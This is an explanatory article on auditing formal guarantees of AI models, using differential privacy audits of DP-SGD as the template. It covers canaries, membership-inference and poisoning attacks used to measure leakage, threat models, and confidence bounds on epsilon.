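# Auditing Formal Safety Guarantees on Deployed AI Models: Privacy Auditing as a Template

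## What a formal guarantee promises and what an audit can show

A formal safety guarantee is a theorem about an AI system: if certain assumptions hold, then some quantity, such as how much a model reveals about any one person in its training data, is at most a certain value. A developer's guarantee for one particular model, input or procedure is usually called a certificate. An audit is an experiment on the real system that tests whether the guarantee is false. In *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (July 2026), Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo tested a method for removing training data from a finished model. They used an image classifier with a nonconvex loss, which can have many separate minima, although by their account the method's certificate holds only for convex losses. They found that the leakage parameter such certificates are meant to limit was at least 142.5 on one split of the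 data and at least 10 on another, on a scale where 8 is already a weak guarantee.

Their reading of the theorem is open to dispute. Zhang, Dong and colleagues, who devised the method, write in *Towards Certified Unlearning for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) that their proof does not need convexity. It does require the trainer to keep the model's weights within a fixed distance of zero, add a large regularising term to the removal step, and add noise in proportion to a bound on the method's error. Under either reading, the guarantee holds only if certain conditions are met, and someone who receives only the model and its certificate cannot tell whether they were.

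Proofs rarely mention the assumption that the computer carries out the mathematics as written. *From Mathematical to Executable Certificates for Machine Unlearning* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that all certified removal methods rely on it, because the analysis covers a mathematical update, while a company releases a file of rounded numbers produced by software. Rounding has already broken guarantees in privacy and in robustness certification whose proofs used exact arithmetic. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and Lefkovitz, 2025), from the US standards institute NIST, uses the term "privacy hazards" for the pitfalls of putting the mathematics of privacy into practice. In principle, one could formally verify the whole system, including its code. But *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a US National Science Foundation workshop,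 describes serious difficulties in scaling formal verification, and notes that testing does scale but gives no formal guarantees. Auditing is a kind of testing, so it can't give formal guarantees either.

### Differential privacy

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* (Annamalai, Balle and colleagues, 2025) dates the start of research on auditing privacy guarantees to 2013. Sarmasarkar and colleagues built their removal audit on methods from this research. The guarantee is differential privacy, a property of a randomised procedure, or mechanism, that takes in a dataset and produces an output. In machine learning, the mechanism is the whole training run and the output is the model.

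The idea is that any given output should be nearly as likely with one person's record in the data as without it. Two datasets are neighbouring if they differ in one record. For Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, this means that one set contains a certain labelled image and the other lacks it; other authors replace one record with another. A mechanism M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

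Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Since D and D′ can swap places, the inequality limits the change in both directions.

Epsilon (ε) limits the factor by which one record may change the probability of an outcome. The limit grows exponentially, so an epsilon of 1 allows a factor of about 2.7 and an epsilon of 8 a factor of about 3,000. Suppose that, without a certain patient's record, training would produce a model with some telltale behaviour once in 10,000 runs. Including the record could raise that to at most 2.7 runs in 10,000 at an epsilon of 1, or about three runs in ten at an epsilon of 8. Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD*, call the worst-case meaning of such a large value "dubious" and explain why developers settle for it. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, the private models they cite reached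 only 60% accuracy at an epsilon near 1 and needed an epsilon near 8 to pass 80%, while models trained without privacy exceed 99%.

Delta (δ) is a small additive slack. Abadi and colleagues describe it as the probability with which the plain epsilon guarantee may fail, and they want it below one over the number of records. A mechanism that picked one of n records at random and published it would satisfy the inequality with an epsilon of 0 and a delta of about 1/n, so a larger delta gives little protection. An epsilon also means little without its delta. Gaussian noise, which most private training uses, gives no finite epsilon when delta is zero, so it matters that the July 2026 figure of 142.5 is for a delta of zero.

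### One step of DP-SGD

The standard way to give a neural network this property is DP-SGD, short for differentially private stochastic gradient descent. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent trains a network in many small steps. At each step the computer takes a batch of examples and works out a gradient for each, which is the direction in which a change to the network's parameters would raise the error on that example fastest. It averages the gradients and moves the parameters a little the opposite way. An odd example can have an enormous gradient, and then a single record steers the whole step. In the version of Abadi and colleagues, one step runs like this:

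1. Sample a batch, putting each of the N training examples into it independently with probability q.
2. Clip each example's gradient g. If its length is above a threshold C, shrink it to length C; otherwise leave it alone. In symbols, g becomes g / max(1, ‖g‖/C).
3. Add up the clipped gradients, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate, and divide by the expected batch size, qN.
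4. Update the parameters by moving them a small distance against this noisy average.

With C = 1 and σ = 4, a gradient of length 5 shrinks to length 1, and one of length 0.3 stays as it is. Adding or removing one record therefore shifts the sum by at most 1, while the noise has a standard deviation of 4 in every direction. Without clipping, nobody would know in advance how long a gradient might be, and so how much noise would hide it. The update causes no further privacy loss, because differential privacy is immune to post-processing. Nasr, Song and colleagues (2021) explain in *Adversary Instantiation* that later computation on the output can't weaken the guarantee if it doesn't use the data again.

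Choosing the batch at random also helps privacy, since a record outside the batch leaks nothing in that step. The proof differs slightly from practice here. Abadi and colleagues assume independent sampling "for ease of analysis", but say that practitioners shuffle the data and cut it into batches for efficiency.

A training run has thousands of steps, and each leaks a little. To add the leaks up, the proof looks at the privacy loss of an output o, defined as

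loss(o) = ln( Pr[M(D) = o] / Pr[M(D′) = o] ),

which measures how strongly that output points to D over D′. The loss is itself random, because the noise is. One could take a worst-case epsilon for every step and add those together, but a large loss is rare in any one step and very unlikely to turn up in all of them, so the total would come out far too high. Abadi and colleagues instead track, for each positive number λ, the log moment

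α(λ) = ln E[exp(λ · loss)],

where E is the average over the mechanism's randomness. Upper bounds on these moments simply add from step to step, even when each step depends on the results of the earlier ones. At the end a tail bound turns the total back into a guarantee: for any chosen ε, the run satisfies the definition with δ equal to the smallest value of exp(α(λ) − λε) over all λ.

For a run of 10,000 steps with q = 0.01, σ = 4 and a delta of one in 100,000, this accounting gives an epsilon of about 1.26, while the best earlier theorem gave 9.34. The factor e^ε falls from roughly 11,000 to 3.5, even though the training run, including its noise, is the same in both cases. The claimed epsilon, which is the upper bound that a proof yields, therefore depends partly on how tight the proof is.

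### The definition as a limit on guessing

There is another way to read the inequality, and it is the one that auditors use. Suppose an attacker knows two neighbouring datasets, one with a certain record and one without it. The attacker sees a single output and has to decide whether the record was in the data. This is called membership inference. The false positive rate (FPR) is how often the attacker reports a record that is absent, and the false negative rate (FNR) is how often the attacker misses one that is present. A mechanism satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy exactly when every attack, on every neighbouring pair, obeys both of these:

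FPR + e^ε · FNR ≥ 1 − δ

e^ε · FPR + FNR ≥ 1 − δ

To derive the second inequality, let S be the set of outputs for which the attacker answers "present". The output lands in S with probability 1 − FNR if the record is present and with probability FPR if it is absent, so the definition gives 1 − FNR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ. The same argument, applied to the outputs for which the attacker answers "absent", gives the first inequality.

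With an epsilon of 1 and a false positive rate of 1%, no attack can detect more than 2.7% of the records that are present, ignoring delta. With an epsilon of 8 and the same false positive rate, the inequalities do not rule out an attack that detects 99.97% of them, though such an attack may not exist.

The simplest mechanism that shows this is randomized response, an old technique for surveys with embarrassing questions. The dataset is one person's true answer, yes or no. The person reports it truthfully with probability p and reports the opposite otherwise. A reported "yes" is then p/(1 − p) times as likely from someone whose true answer is yes as from someone whose true answer is no. With delta at zero, e^ε = p/(1 − p), so p = e^ε/(e^ε + 1). Telling the truth three times in four gives an epsilon of ln 3, about 1.1. An epsilon of 1 corresponds to telling the truth 73% of the time, and an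 epsilon of 8 to 99.97%.

The attacker does best by believing the answer. In the three-in-four case, both error rates are then 1/4, and 1/4 + 3 · 1/4 = 1, exactly at the limit. *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski, 2023) shows that, for any mechanism with a given epsilon and a delta of zero, if a coin flip decides whether a record is included, an attacker can guess the flip correctly with probability at most e^ε/(e^ε + 1). Randomized response reaches that maximum, so an auditor can treat it as the worst case.

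### Upper bounds from proofs, lower bounds from attacks

Suppose a programmer claims that a randomized-response program has an epsilon of 1.1, but a bug makes it report the true answer nine times in ten. Its actual epsilon is ln 9, about 2.2. An auditor who repeatedly runs the program on known answers will find that about 90% of the reports are true and, after allowing for chance with a confidence interval, can reject the claim. Now suppose the auditor's equipment flips three in every eight reports. The auditor's guesses are then right only 60% of the time, which supports a lower bound on epsilon of only ln(0.6/0.4), about 0.4. This bound is valid, but it is too low to refute the programmer's false claim.

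The same thing happens with large models, for a reason that sits in the definition. Following Modi and colleagues, the true epsilon is the logarithm of the largest value that the ratio

(Pr[M(D) ∈ S] − δ) / Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

takes over all neighbouring pairs and all sets of outputs. Nobody can try them all. A proof covers them by reasoning and gives an upper bound. An attack settles on one pair of datasets and one rule for guessing, and the auditor estimates how often the guesses succeed, which gives a lower bound. One pair and one set of outputs that break the inequality are enough to refute the claim. To confirm it by experiment, an auditor would have to rule out every pair and every set.

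An audit's confidence level limits how often it rejects a correct program, but not how often it passes a broken one, which depends on how good the attack was. Annamalai and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that if an auditor fails to refute a guarantee, programmers and clients "can be assured" that the code satisfies it, at a confidence of, say, 95% or 99.999%. They come close to this point themselves when they observe that an algorithm that approved every program would meet their formal definition of an auditor, and they ask for further properties for that reason.

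A measured lower bound far below the claimed epsilon has several possible explanations, and the two numbers alone are not enough to tell which apply. The attack may have been weak, as with the garbled reports. The proof may have been loose. On the 10,000-step run above, an audit that measured 1.2 would have looked like a failure next to the old claim of 9.34, although it would have been nearly perfect. The proof may also assume an attacker who sees more than any real one does. Standard analyses of DP-SGD treat the parameters after every step as public, but Modi and colleagues note that it is often more realistic to assume that developers publish only the final model, or only let people query it. Against that weaker attacker, the true epsilon may be well below the claimed value even if the proof is correct. When Steinke and colleagues audited DP-SGD with access to only the final model, their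 bounds fell well short of the theory. They thought it plausible that the analysis overstates the leakage in that setting, and also plausible that their attacks were too weak.

A measured bound above the claimed epsilon is much more informative than one below it. Apart from the small chance of a false alarm that the confidence level allows, the two numbers cannot both be right about the same mechanism. Either the proof contains an error, the code does not do what the proof describes, or an assumption about the data or the hardware does not hold. Such faults are not unusual. Annamalai and colleagues cite two groups who manually checked published versions of one basic tool, the sparse vector technique, and found that most were not differentially private at all. The measured bound does not identify the fault, so somebody still has to read the code and the proof. The audit is worth checking first,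 because the auditor may have tested a different claim from the one the developer made. For example, replacing a record amounts to removing one and adding another, so a mechanism with an epsilon of 1 for adding or removing records can have an epsilon as high as 2 for replacing them. A measured bound of 1.5 from a replacement test would therefore not contradict the developer's claim.

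## Stating the claim and designing the test

An auditor can avoid mismatches like the one between an add-or-remove claim and a replacement test by writing down the full claim before choosing an attack. This is the first of eight steps. The example here is DP-SGD, but the steps follow the same order for any guarantee that an audit can test.

1. Write the claim as an inequality with a parameter. For a privacy claim, this is the definition of differential privacy with its numbers filled in, say an epsilon of 4 and a delta of one in 100,000.
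2. List every assumption behind the proof, including those about software and hardware.
3. Define a game in which the parameter limits how often an attacker can win. In a privacy audit, the attacker guesses whether the training data contained a canary, which is an example that the auditor plants.
4. Play the game on the system as the developer runs it, and record each guess next to the right answer.
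5. Convert the counts of right and wrong guesses into a bound on the parameter, at a confidence level fixed beforehand.
6. Compare the bound with the claimed value.
7. Diagnose any gap, by changing one part of the system or the attack at a time and measuring again.
8. Report the bound together with the claim, the assumptions and the powers of the attacker.

### Listing the assumptions

The list in step 2 tends to be too short. In *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025) studied how researchers handle assumptions in cyber-physical systems, such as robots and self-driving cars, where software senses and controls physical things. They extracted 321 guarantees and 423 assumptions from 104 papers published between 2014 and 2024. In their account, if a mathematical model has some property, and the assumptions hold for that model and the machine it describes, then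 the machine has the property too.

Of the labels that Li and colleagues attached to the papers' assumptions, 54% concerned the mathematical model and only 8.5% concerned sensing and perception, even though a car with a flawless controller can still crash if it misses an obstacle. Conditions on neural networks, such as a limit on how sharply the output may change with the input, were also rare. Li and colleagues could count only the assumptions that were written down, so they infer omissions from how seldom a topic appears. They also acknowledge that their broad label for modelling may include some assumptions that belonged elsewhere. The pattern is still a useful warning for DP-SGD, where the data loader, the random number generator, the number format and the release process connect the mathematics to the world, and a paper with a correct proof may mention none of them.

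| Assumption | What the proof needs | Check in the code | Check by experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring rule | Datasets that differ by one added or removed record, or by one replaced record | Find the rule that the epsilon calculation uses, and any other quantity that depends on the number of records | For add-or-remove, train with and without the canary; for replacement, swap the canary for another record |
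| Batch sampling | Each record enters each batch independently with probability q | See whether the data loader draws records independently or shuffles the dataset and cuts it up | Log the batches and look at their sizes and at how often each record appears |
| Clipping | No record moves the sum of gradients by more than C | Confirm that the code clips each example's gradient, not the batch average | Turn off the noise, insert an example with an enormous gradient and measure how far the sum moves |
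| Noise generation | Fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC, in every coordinate and at every step | Check the scale, the handling of random seeds and the order of operations | Train on batches with zero gradients; measure the spread of the updates and any correlation between steps |
| Arithmetic | Exact real numbers | Look up the number format and the routine that turns random bits into noise | Search for outputs that rounding allows under one dataset and rules out under its neighbour |
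| What is released | Nothing that depends on the data, apart from the noisy updates and whatever follows from them | List every checkpoint, log and tuned setting that outsiders can see | Run the attack on each of those outputs |
| Unit protected | One record, or one person if the proof covers all of a person's records | See whether sampling and clipping treat a person's records as a group, and find the most records anyone has | Plant all the records of one invented person as a single canary |

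Some of these checks are easy to run. With independent sampling at q = 0.01, batch sizes vary, and in any 100 steps about 37% of the records never appear in a batch. If every batch in the log has the same size and every record appears once per 100 steps, the code is shuffling. Modi and colleagues say it is common practice to train on shuffled batches and then report the epsilon for independent sampling at the equivalent rate, although the theorem does not formally apply.

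The unit matters because a guarantee for one record weakens quickly when applied to several. If k records change together, epsilon can be k times as large. Under a claim of epsilon 1 per photograph, someone with ten photographs in the dataset may be protected only at epsilon 10, which raises the factor e^epsilon in the guarantee from about 2.7 to about 22,000.

Assumptions can also interact in ways that are hard to spot from the proof alone. In the version of DP-SGD described earlier, step 3 ends by dividing the noisy sum by qN. In *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD*, Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) compared published proofs with the code of Opacus, Meta's library for private training, and found that the proofs omit this division. Under the add-or-remove rule, N differs by one between neighbouring datasets, so the division slightly changes the scale of the noise, and that scale can be estimated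 from many coordinates when the network has many parameters. When they tested for this with audits on small datasets, they measured more leakage than the proofs allow.

Reading code and running experiments catch different faults. Annamalai and colleagues note that manual analysis can miss subtle details, and that the type systems built to check privacy code automatically assume the basic noise routines are correct and don't work well on algorithms as complicated as DP-SGD. An experiment tests the code without assuming any part of it is correct, but it only finds faults that change the outcome of the particular game the auditor plays. Auditors don't always state their own assumptions either, and the same survey found several key auditing papers that don't specify which neighbouring rule they use.

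### Setting up the game

*Adversary Instantiation* divides the privacy game among three roles. A "crafter" builds two datasets that differ in one example. A trainer picks one at random and trains on it, and the attacker has no access to this step. A "distinguisher" receives both datasets and whatever the trainer releases, and guesses which dataset the trainer used. The auditor plays all three roles, so they know whether each guess is right. Each round yields only one guess, so the auditor repeats the game until they can estimate the error rates precisely enough.

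This game, in which the attacker knows both datasets, is a stricter test of the system than the usual membership inference test. In the usual test, the attacker has the model and one candidate record, and knows only the general population that the data came from. Bernau, Keller and colleagues (2021) prove in *Quantifying Identifiability to Choose and Audit ε in Differentially Private Deep Learning* that anyone who can win the usual test can also win this game by ignoring the extra information. Protection against the better-informed attacker therefore also covers the other one.

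They also explain why auditors plant canaries when the dataset is full of real records. DP-SGD adds enough noise to hide a record that moves the sum of gradients by the full clipping length C. Real records tend to resemble one another, so swapping one photograph of a car for another may move the sum far less than the worst case. The result of an attack on ordinary records would then reflect how similar they are to other records, and an unusual record in next year's data could leak much more.

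An auditor who plants canaries needs the developer's cooperation, because someone has to add the canary before training, leave it out of other runs and record which runs included it. An outsider who has only the finished model cannot run this test.

### What the attacker sees, plants and scores

The auditor must next decide how powerful the attacker is. Papers often label the options "white-box" and "black-box", but Modi and colleagues complain that authors use these terms inconsistently. They separate what the attacker can see from what the attacker can change.

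An attacker may see only the final model or the model after every training step. The standard proof assumes the attacker sees every step, and nobody knows how to prove a good bound for deep networks without that assumption. Attackers also differ in what they can change, and Annamalai and colleagues distinguish three kinds of canary accordingly. A sample canary is one ordinary training example, such as an image with the wrong label. With a gradient canary, the attacker inserts an arbitrary gradient directly into the training step. With a dataset canary, the attacker chooses all of the data.

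Giving the attacker more power usually raises the bound, but it makes the test less realistic or the model unusable. Nobody would deploy a model trained on a dataset that an attacker designed to make the canary visible. Gradient canaries require changes to the training code, and a planted gradient that already has length C doesn't test the clipping code, so the audit can miss a bug there. Sample canaries don't require these changes, and they resemble an attack that an outsider could carry out by slipping a record into the data.

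Which attacker is realistic depends on the deployment. In federated learning, many devices or companies train a shared model by exchanging updates, so a participant can see intermediate models and submit a made-up gradient. Modi and colleagues point out that a company training on its own servers can enforce a weaker threat model by computing the gradients itself and publishing no checkpoints. The threat model is therefore another assumption to check, and a single leaked checkpoint would violate it.

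The attacker also needs a score, a number that tends to differ when the canary is present. If only the final model is visible, the usual score is the model's loss on the canary, which measures how badly the model predicts the label the auditor gave the canary. A network that has memorised a mislabelled image will have a lower loss on it than one trained without it. In *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023) tried several canaries for their tests with planted examples, including mislabelled images, blank images and images optimised to produce an unusual gradient.

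An auditor who can see every step can do much better. Nasr and colleagues score each step by multiplying the noisy sum of gradients by the canary's gradient, coordinate by coordinate, and adding up the results. Their strongest canary is a gradient of length C that lies entirely in one coordinate, so the score is in effect the value of that coordinate. Suppose that C = 1 and σ = 4, the canary is in every batch, and the other examples contribute almost nothing to that coordinate. The score then averages 1 with the canary and 0 without it, with a standard deviation of 4 either way. A single step reveals very little, but over 400 steps the scores add up to about 400 with the canary and about 0 without it, with a standard deviation of only 80. An attacker who guesses that the canary was present whenever the total exceeds 200 will be wrong less than 1% of the time.

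Nasr and colleagues treat each training step as a separate trial, so they need only two training runs where earlier audits needed thousands. However, they measure the leakage of single steps and must rely on theory to combine these measurements into a figure for the whole run.

Putting the canary in every batch also illustrates step 7, because it removes the effect of random sampling and leaves only clipping and noise to test. An audit with sampling may give a bound above the claim. If an audit with the canary in every batch also gives a bound above the claim for that setting, the fault is probably outside the sampling code. However, an audit that always includes the canary cannot detect a sampling bug.

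### How the bounds rose with stronger attackers

Past audits of DP-SGD show how much the result depends on these choices. In *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning*, Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea (2020) audited it by poisoning, which means planting data designed to change the model. For a small neural network trained on shopping records with a claimed epsilon of 4, ordinary membership inference gave a lower bound on epsilon of 0.04, while their poisoning attack gave 0.46.

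Clipping defeats the obvious attacks. A standard poisoning method stamps a small pattern on some images, gives them a wrong label and relies on the large gradients that result, which clipping shrinks. On a dataset of clothing images, this method gave at most 0.11 even with the noise turned off, which removes the privacy guarantee. An auditor who used only this attack could have passed a program that added no noise. Jagielski and colleagues instead looked for the direction in which the training data vary least and placed their poisoned example along it, so that its gradient would stand out even after clipping.

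Their results also depended on how much the networks' starting parameters, which are normally random, varied between runs. On the clothing images, with a claimed epsilon of 4 and a clipping length of 1, the measured bound was 0.75 when every run started from the same parameters and 0.10 when the starting parameters varied most. Training accuracy was between 96% and 98% throughout. The proof doesn't rely on this randomness and holds for any fixed starting point, so an auditor may legitimately pick one that makes the attack easier.

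Jagielski and colleagues compare privacy auditing to cryptanalysis, the practice of attacking ciphers to learn which ones to trust. They think it is hopeless to try to anticipate every future attack, so they don't propose measuring privacy by experiment alone. The comparison seems right up to a point, but a cipher gains credibility by surviving years of attacks from many people, while a private model may be audited only once, with a single attack.

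A year later, *Adversary Instantiation* tested six attackers of increasing strength. The weakest could only query the final model and had to detect an ordinary record. On CIFAR-10, with a claimed epsilon of 4, this attacker detected the record in 1.7% of the runs that included it and raised a false alarm in 0.2% of the others, which gave a lower bound of 0.31 on epsilon. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the same attack did barely better than chance, perhaps because the digits look alike.

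Designing a malicious example raised the bounds. Letting the attacker see every intermediate model as well helped only slightly, possibly because the attacker's score still used only losses. An attacker who could plant a new example at every step raised the bound on the shopping data from 0.25 to 0.37, at a claimed epsilon of 2. An attacker who inserted gradients directly reached a bound of 0.3 at a claimed epsilon of 1.

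The strongest attacker also controlled the dataset. This attacker labeled every ordinary example with the untrained network's own prediction, so those examples produced almost no gradient. It also set the learning rate to zero, so the network never changed. The proof covers even useless training like this. Only the noise then hid the canary, and the attack reached an epsilon of 3.6 against a claimed 4.

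That last figure showed that the claimed epsilon is nearly exact for an attacker with every power the proof allows, so no cleverer proof could lower it much without new assumptions. The low figures for weaker attackers were harder to interpret. According to the 2021 paper, better attacks alone were unlikely to close the gap entirely, but later work has narrowed it a good deal. Nasr and colleagues showed in 2023 that an attacker who sees every update and inserts gradients does not need a malicious dataset, since their bounds nearly matched the theory on ordinary data. Annamalai and De Cristofaro (2024), in *Nearly Tight Black-Box Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, returned to the attacker who sees only the final model and used the freedom to choose the starting parameters. At a claimed epsilon of 10, they measured 7.21 on MNIST and 6.95 on CIFAR-10 with samples of 1,000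 records, and 6.48 and 4.96 with the full datasets. The 0.31 measured in 2021 was therefore far too low an estimate of how much a private image classifier can leak.

The number of trials also limits how high a bound an audit can produce. *Adversary Instantiation* mostly used 1,000 trials per experiment, and with that many, even an attacker who never guessed wrong could not have produced a bound above 5.60. Jagielski and colleagues used 500 trials and a stricter confidence level, which capped their bound at 4.54. An audit of that size cannot refute a claimed epsilon of 8, however bad the code. More trials take more compute, and the experiments with the weakest of the six attackers alone took 3,000 hours of GPU time on small networks.

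### Efficient, end-to-end and tight

Annamalai and colleagues set three aims for an audit. It should be efficient, needing only a few runs of the mechanism, typically one or two. It should be end-to-end, with the auditor supplying inputs and observing outputs but not modifying the mechanism. It should also be tight, with a measured bound close to the true epsilon. They collected 45 relevant papers up to January 2025 and found that audits had met all three aims only for simple mechanisms, such as adding Gaussian noise to a single number.

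For DP-SGD, these aims conflict. Audits that leave the training code unchanged had been loose, except for one that the survey found, which audited only logistic regression, a much simpler model than a deep network. Among audits that needed only one run and covered all of it, the best result was about 4.5 at a claimed epsilon of 8, even with gradient canaries and access to every intermediate model. Modi and colleagues use a looser standard and call audits within about 30% of the claimed value nearly tight. The 7.21 on MNIST meets that standard, but the 4.96 on the full CIFAR-10 does not.

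Better attacks alone may not make an audit tight, because when a proof is loose, even a perfect attack can fall well short of the proven bound. Annamalai and colleagues accept that tight end-to-end audits may first require tighter proofs.

Until then, an auditor has to give something up, and should choose what based on the purpose of the audit. An auditor looking for bugs in the noise or clipping code can reasonably sacrifice realism, since a powerful attacker makes even a modest error visible. An auditor who wants to know what outsiders could learn from a released model should leave the training code unchanged and do more runs. The two audits will give different numbers for the same model, and neither can replace the other.

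### What another guarantee needs

The eight steps are mostly not specific to privacy, but they require a guarantee to contain a number that a measurement could contradict, such as a promise that a vehicle will collide on at most 1% of trips. No observation could falsify a bare promise that a model is safe. Li and colleagues left statements such as "we assume the environment behaves reasonably" out of their count for the same reason.

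The number also has to limit how often an attacker, or chance, can produce a failure, and the test has to match the terms of that limit. Differential privacy covers every pair of neighbouring datasets, so the auditor can choose the pair most likely to expose a violation. A promised error rate usually covers only inputs drawn from a stated distribution, so an auditor who hand-picks the hardest inputs is testing a different claim. But random samples from the right distribution can support an error-rate claim as well as refute it, whereas a finite set of privacy attacks can only refute a privacy claim.

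Trials must be repeatable under the same conditions. A guarantee that allows no failures is the easy case, since one confirmed counterexample refutes it. If the guarantee allows failures with some small probability, the auditor needs enough independent trials to estimate that probability. Supporting a claim of at most one collision per million trips, at 95% confidence, would take about three million trips without a collision.

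Finally, the auditor must know the right answer in each trial. In a privacy audit, the auditor already knows it, having decided whether to plant the canary. The right answer is much harder to establish when the failure is something like a harmful reply from a chatbot, and a person or another model has to judge each case. The judge's mistakes then affect the count along with the system's, so the auditor has to measure how often the judge is wrong before turning the count into a bound.

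## Turning attack results into a bound

Step 5 turns the attack's counts of right and wrong guesses into a lower bound on epsilon. Suppose an auditor trains a model 1,000 times with a canary in the data and 1,000 times without it, and fixes the attack's threshold beforehand. The attack detects the canary in 400 of the runs that include it and raises a false alarm in 20 of the others. The observed true positive rate (TPR), the share of present canaries that the attack detects, is 0.4, and the false positive rate is 0.02. The developer's claim has a delta of 0.00001.

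### The formula and its confidence limits

Since TPR is 1 − FNR, one of the two limits on guessing given earlier is TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ. Solving for epsilon gives

ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR).

The other limit gives the mirrored inequality

ε ≥ ln((TNR − δ) / FNR),

where TNR, the true negative rate, is 1 − FPR. Both must hold, so the auditor keeps the larger value. In the example the first is ln(0.39999/0.02), about 3.0, and the second is ln(0.97999/0.6), about 0.5. The first inequality gives high values for attacks that almost never raise a false alarm, even if they miss most canaries. The second does so for attacks that almost never miss.

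The figure of 3.0 is only a point estimate. If the real false positive rate were 3%, the attack would still raise 20 or fewer false alarms about 3% of the time, and the estimate would then be too high. On a tight audit, a point estimate is above the true epsilon roughly half the time, so an auditor who compared it with the claimed epsilon would wrongly flag many correct programs.

Auditors therefore replace each observed rate with a confidence limit, usually by a method that the statisticians Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. The upper limit on the false positive rate is the highest rate at which 20 or fewer false alarms would still turn up 2.5% of the time. For x events in n runs, the 97.5% limits are

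upper limit = Beta⁻¹(0.975; x + 1, n − x)

lower limit = Beta⁻¹(0.025; x, n − x + 1),

where Beta⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative beta distribution, a standard function in spreadsheets. The method works from the exact binomial distribution, so it stays valid when the counts are small.

In the example, the upper limit on the false positive rate is 0.0307 and the lower limit on the true positive rate is 0.3695. The lower bound on epsilon is ln(0.36949/0.0307), or about 2.5. Each limit fails at most 2.5% of the time, so both hold at least 95% of the time. The mirrored inequality uses the same two limits, so taking the larger result does not lower the confidence level. This audit would refute a claimed epsilon of 2 but not one of 2.8, although the point estimate is above both.

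About 0.43 of the drop from 3.0 to 2.5 comes from the false positive rate and only 0.08 from the true positive rate, because a rate estimated from 20 events is much less precise than one estimated from 400. An auditor who can train a few more models should usually train them without the canary. If the lower limit on the true positive rate is no higher than delta, the first inequality gives no positive bound, and *Practical Auditing of Differentially Private Graph Release Mechanisms* (2026) sets the result to zero.

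### How the number of runs caps the result

Suppose the attack is perfect, with 1,000 detections and no false alarms. The point estimate is infinite because the formula divides by zero. But a false positive rate of 0.0037 would produce no false alarms in 1,000 runs 2.5% of the time, so 0.0037 is the upper limit on that rate. The false negative rate has the same limit, so the bound is ln(0.9963/0.0037), or about 5.6, the cap mentioned earlier for audits with 1,000 trials.

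The cap grows with the logarithm of the number of runs, as Modi and colleagues also show. Ten times as many runs would raise it from 5.6 to 7.9. Refuting a claimed epsilon of 8 would take at least 11,000 runs of each kind, even with a perfect attack. Each further unit of epsilon multiplies that number by about 2.7.

Modi and colleagues also describe a problem with attacks that detect very few canaries but raise even fewer false alarms. Suppose an attack makes 11 detections in 10,000 runs with the canary and one false alarm in 10,000 runs without it. The point estimate is ln 11, about 2.4, but the confidence intervals for the two rates overlap, so the bound is zero. More runs don't help if the counts remain at 11 and one. With a delta of 0.00001, the gap between the estimate and the bound starts to close only at around a million runs.

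### Assuming a Gaussian trade-off curve

The direct formula makes no assumption about how the mechanism works. In 2023, Nasr and colleagues got much higher bounds by using what the auditor knows about the noise. Their method relies on the trade-off curve, which gives the lowest false negative rate that any attack can reach at each false positive rate. An epsilon and a delta limit this curve with two straight lines. The curve for randomized response follows those lines, while the curve for Gaussian noise is smooth and touches them only at extreme error rates.

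A mechanism satisfies Gaussian differential privacy with parameter mu (μ) if telling two neighbouring datasets apart is at least as hard as telling apart two normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1 and means that differ by μ. In the earlier example with σ = 4 and 400 steps, the average scores with and without the canary were five standard deviations apart, so μ is 5. Writing Φ for the cumulative standard normal distribution, the guarantee requires

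FNR ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − FPR) − μ),

which rearranges to

μ ≥ Φ⁻¹(1 − FPR) − Φ⁻¹(FNR).

The auditor inserts the same upper limits as before, 0.0307 for the false positive rate and 0.6305 for the false negative rate. That gives 1.87 − 0.33, so μ is at least 1.54. To convert this into an epsilon, the auditor solves

δ = Φ(−ε/μ + μ/2) − e^ε · Φ(−ε/μ − μ/2)

for ε at the claimed delta. The answer is about 7.3, nearly three times the direct bound of 2.5 and well above the direct cap of 5.6. Under the Gaussian assumption, the cap for a perfect attack over these runs would be about 36.

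The runs are the same, so the extra 4.8 comes from the assumption. The direct formula uses the ratio of detections to false alarms at the threshold the auditor tested, which is about 12. On a Gaussian curve, this ratio keeps growing as the threshold rises. Once delta is subtracted from the detection rate, the ratio that determines epsilon peaks at a threshold where the attack would detect the canary in about 4 runs out of 100,000 and raise a false alarm once in 50 million. These rates are too low to measure in 2,000 runs, so the auditor infers them from the assumed curve.

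For a truly Gaussian mechanism, the direct method can understate epsilon even with unlimited data. In an example from Nasr and colleagues, Gaussian noise gives an epsilon of 1, but the best possible attack at a threshold with a false positive rate of about 23% yields a direct bound of only 0.3. A better threshold lies so far out in the tail that, in their worst-case test, the direct method needed 100 million observations to approach the true value, while the Gaussian method needed about 1,000.

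### What the assumption did for audits of CIFAR-10

Nasr and colleagues tested both methods on a network trained on CIFAR-10, with planted gradients and an attacker who saw every training step. At a claimed epsilon of 1, the direct method gave a lower bound of 0.41 and the trade-off curve gave 0.75. At a claimed epsilon of 8, the bounds were 3.63 and 5.80. Both methods used the same attack, so much of the gap in earlier audits came from how the bound was calculated.

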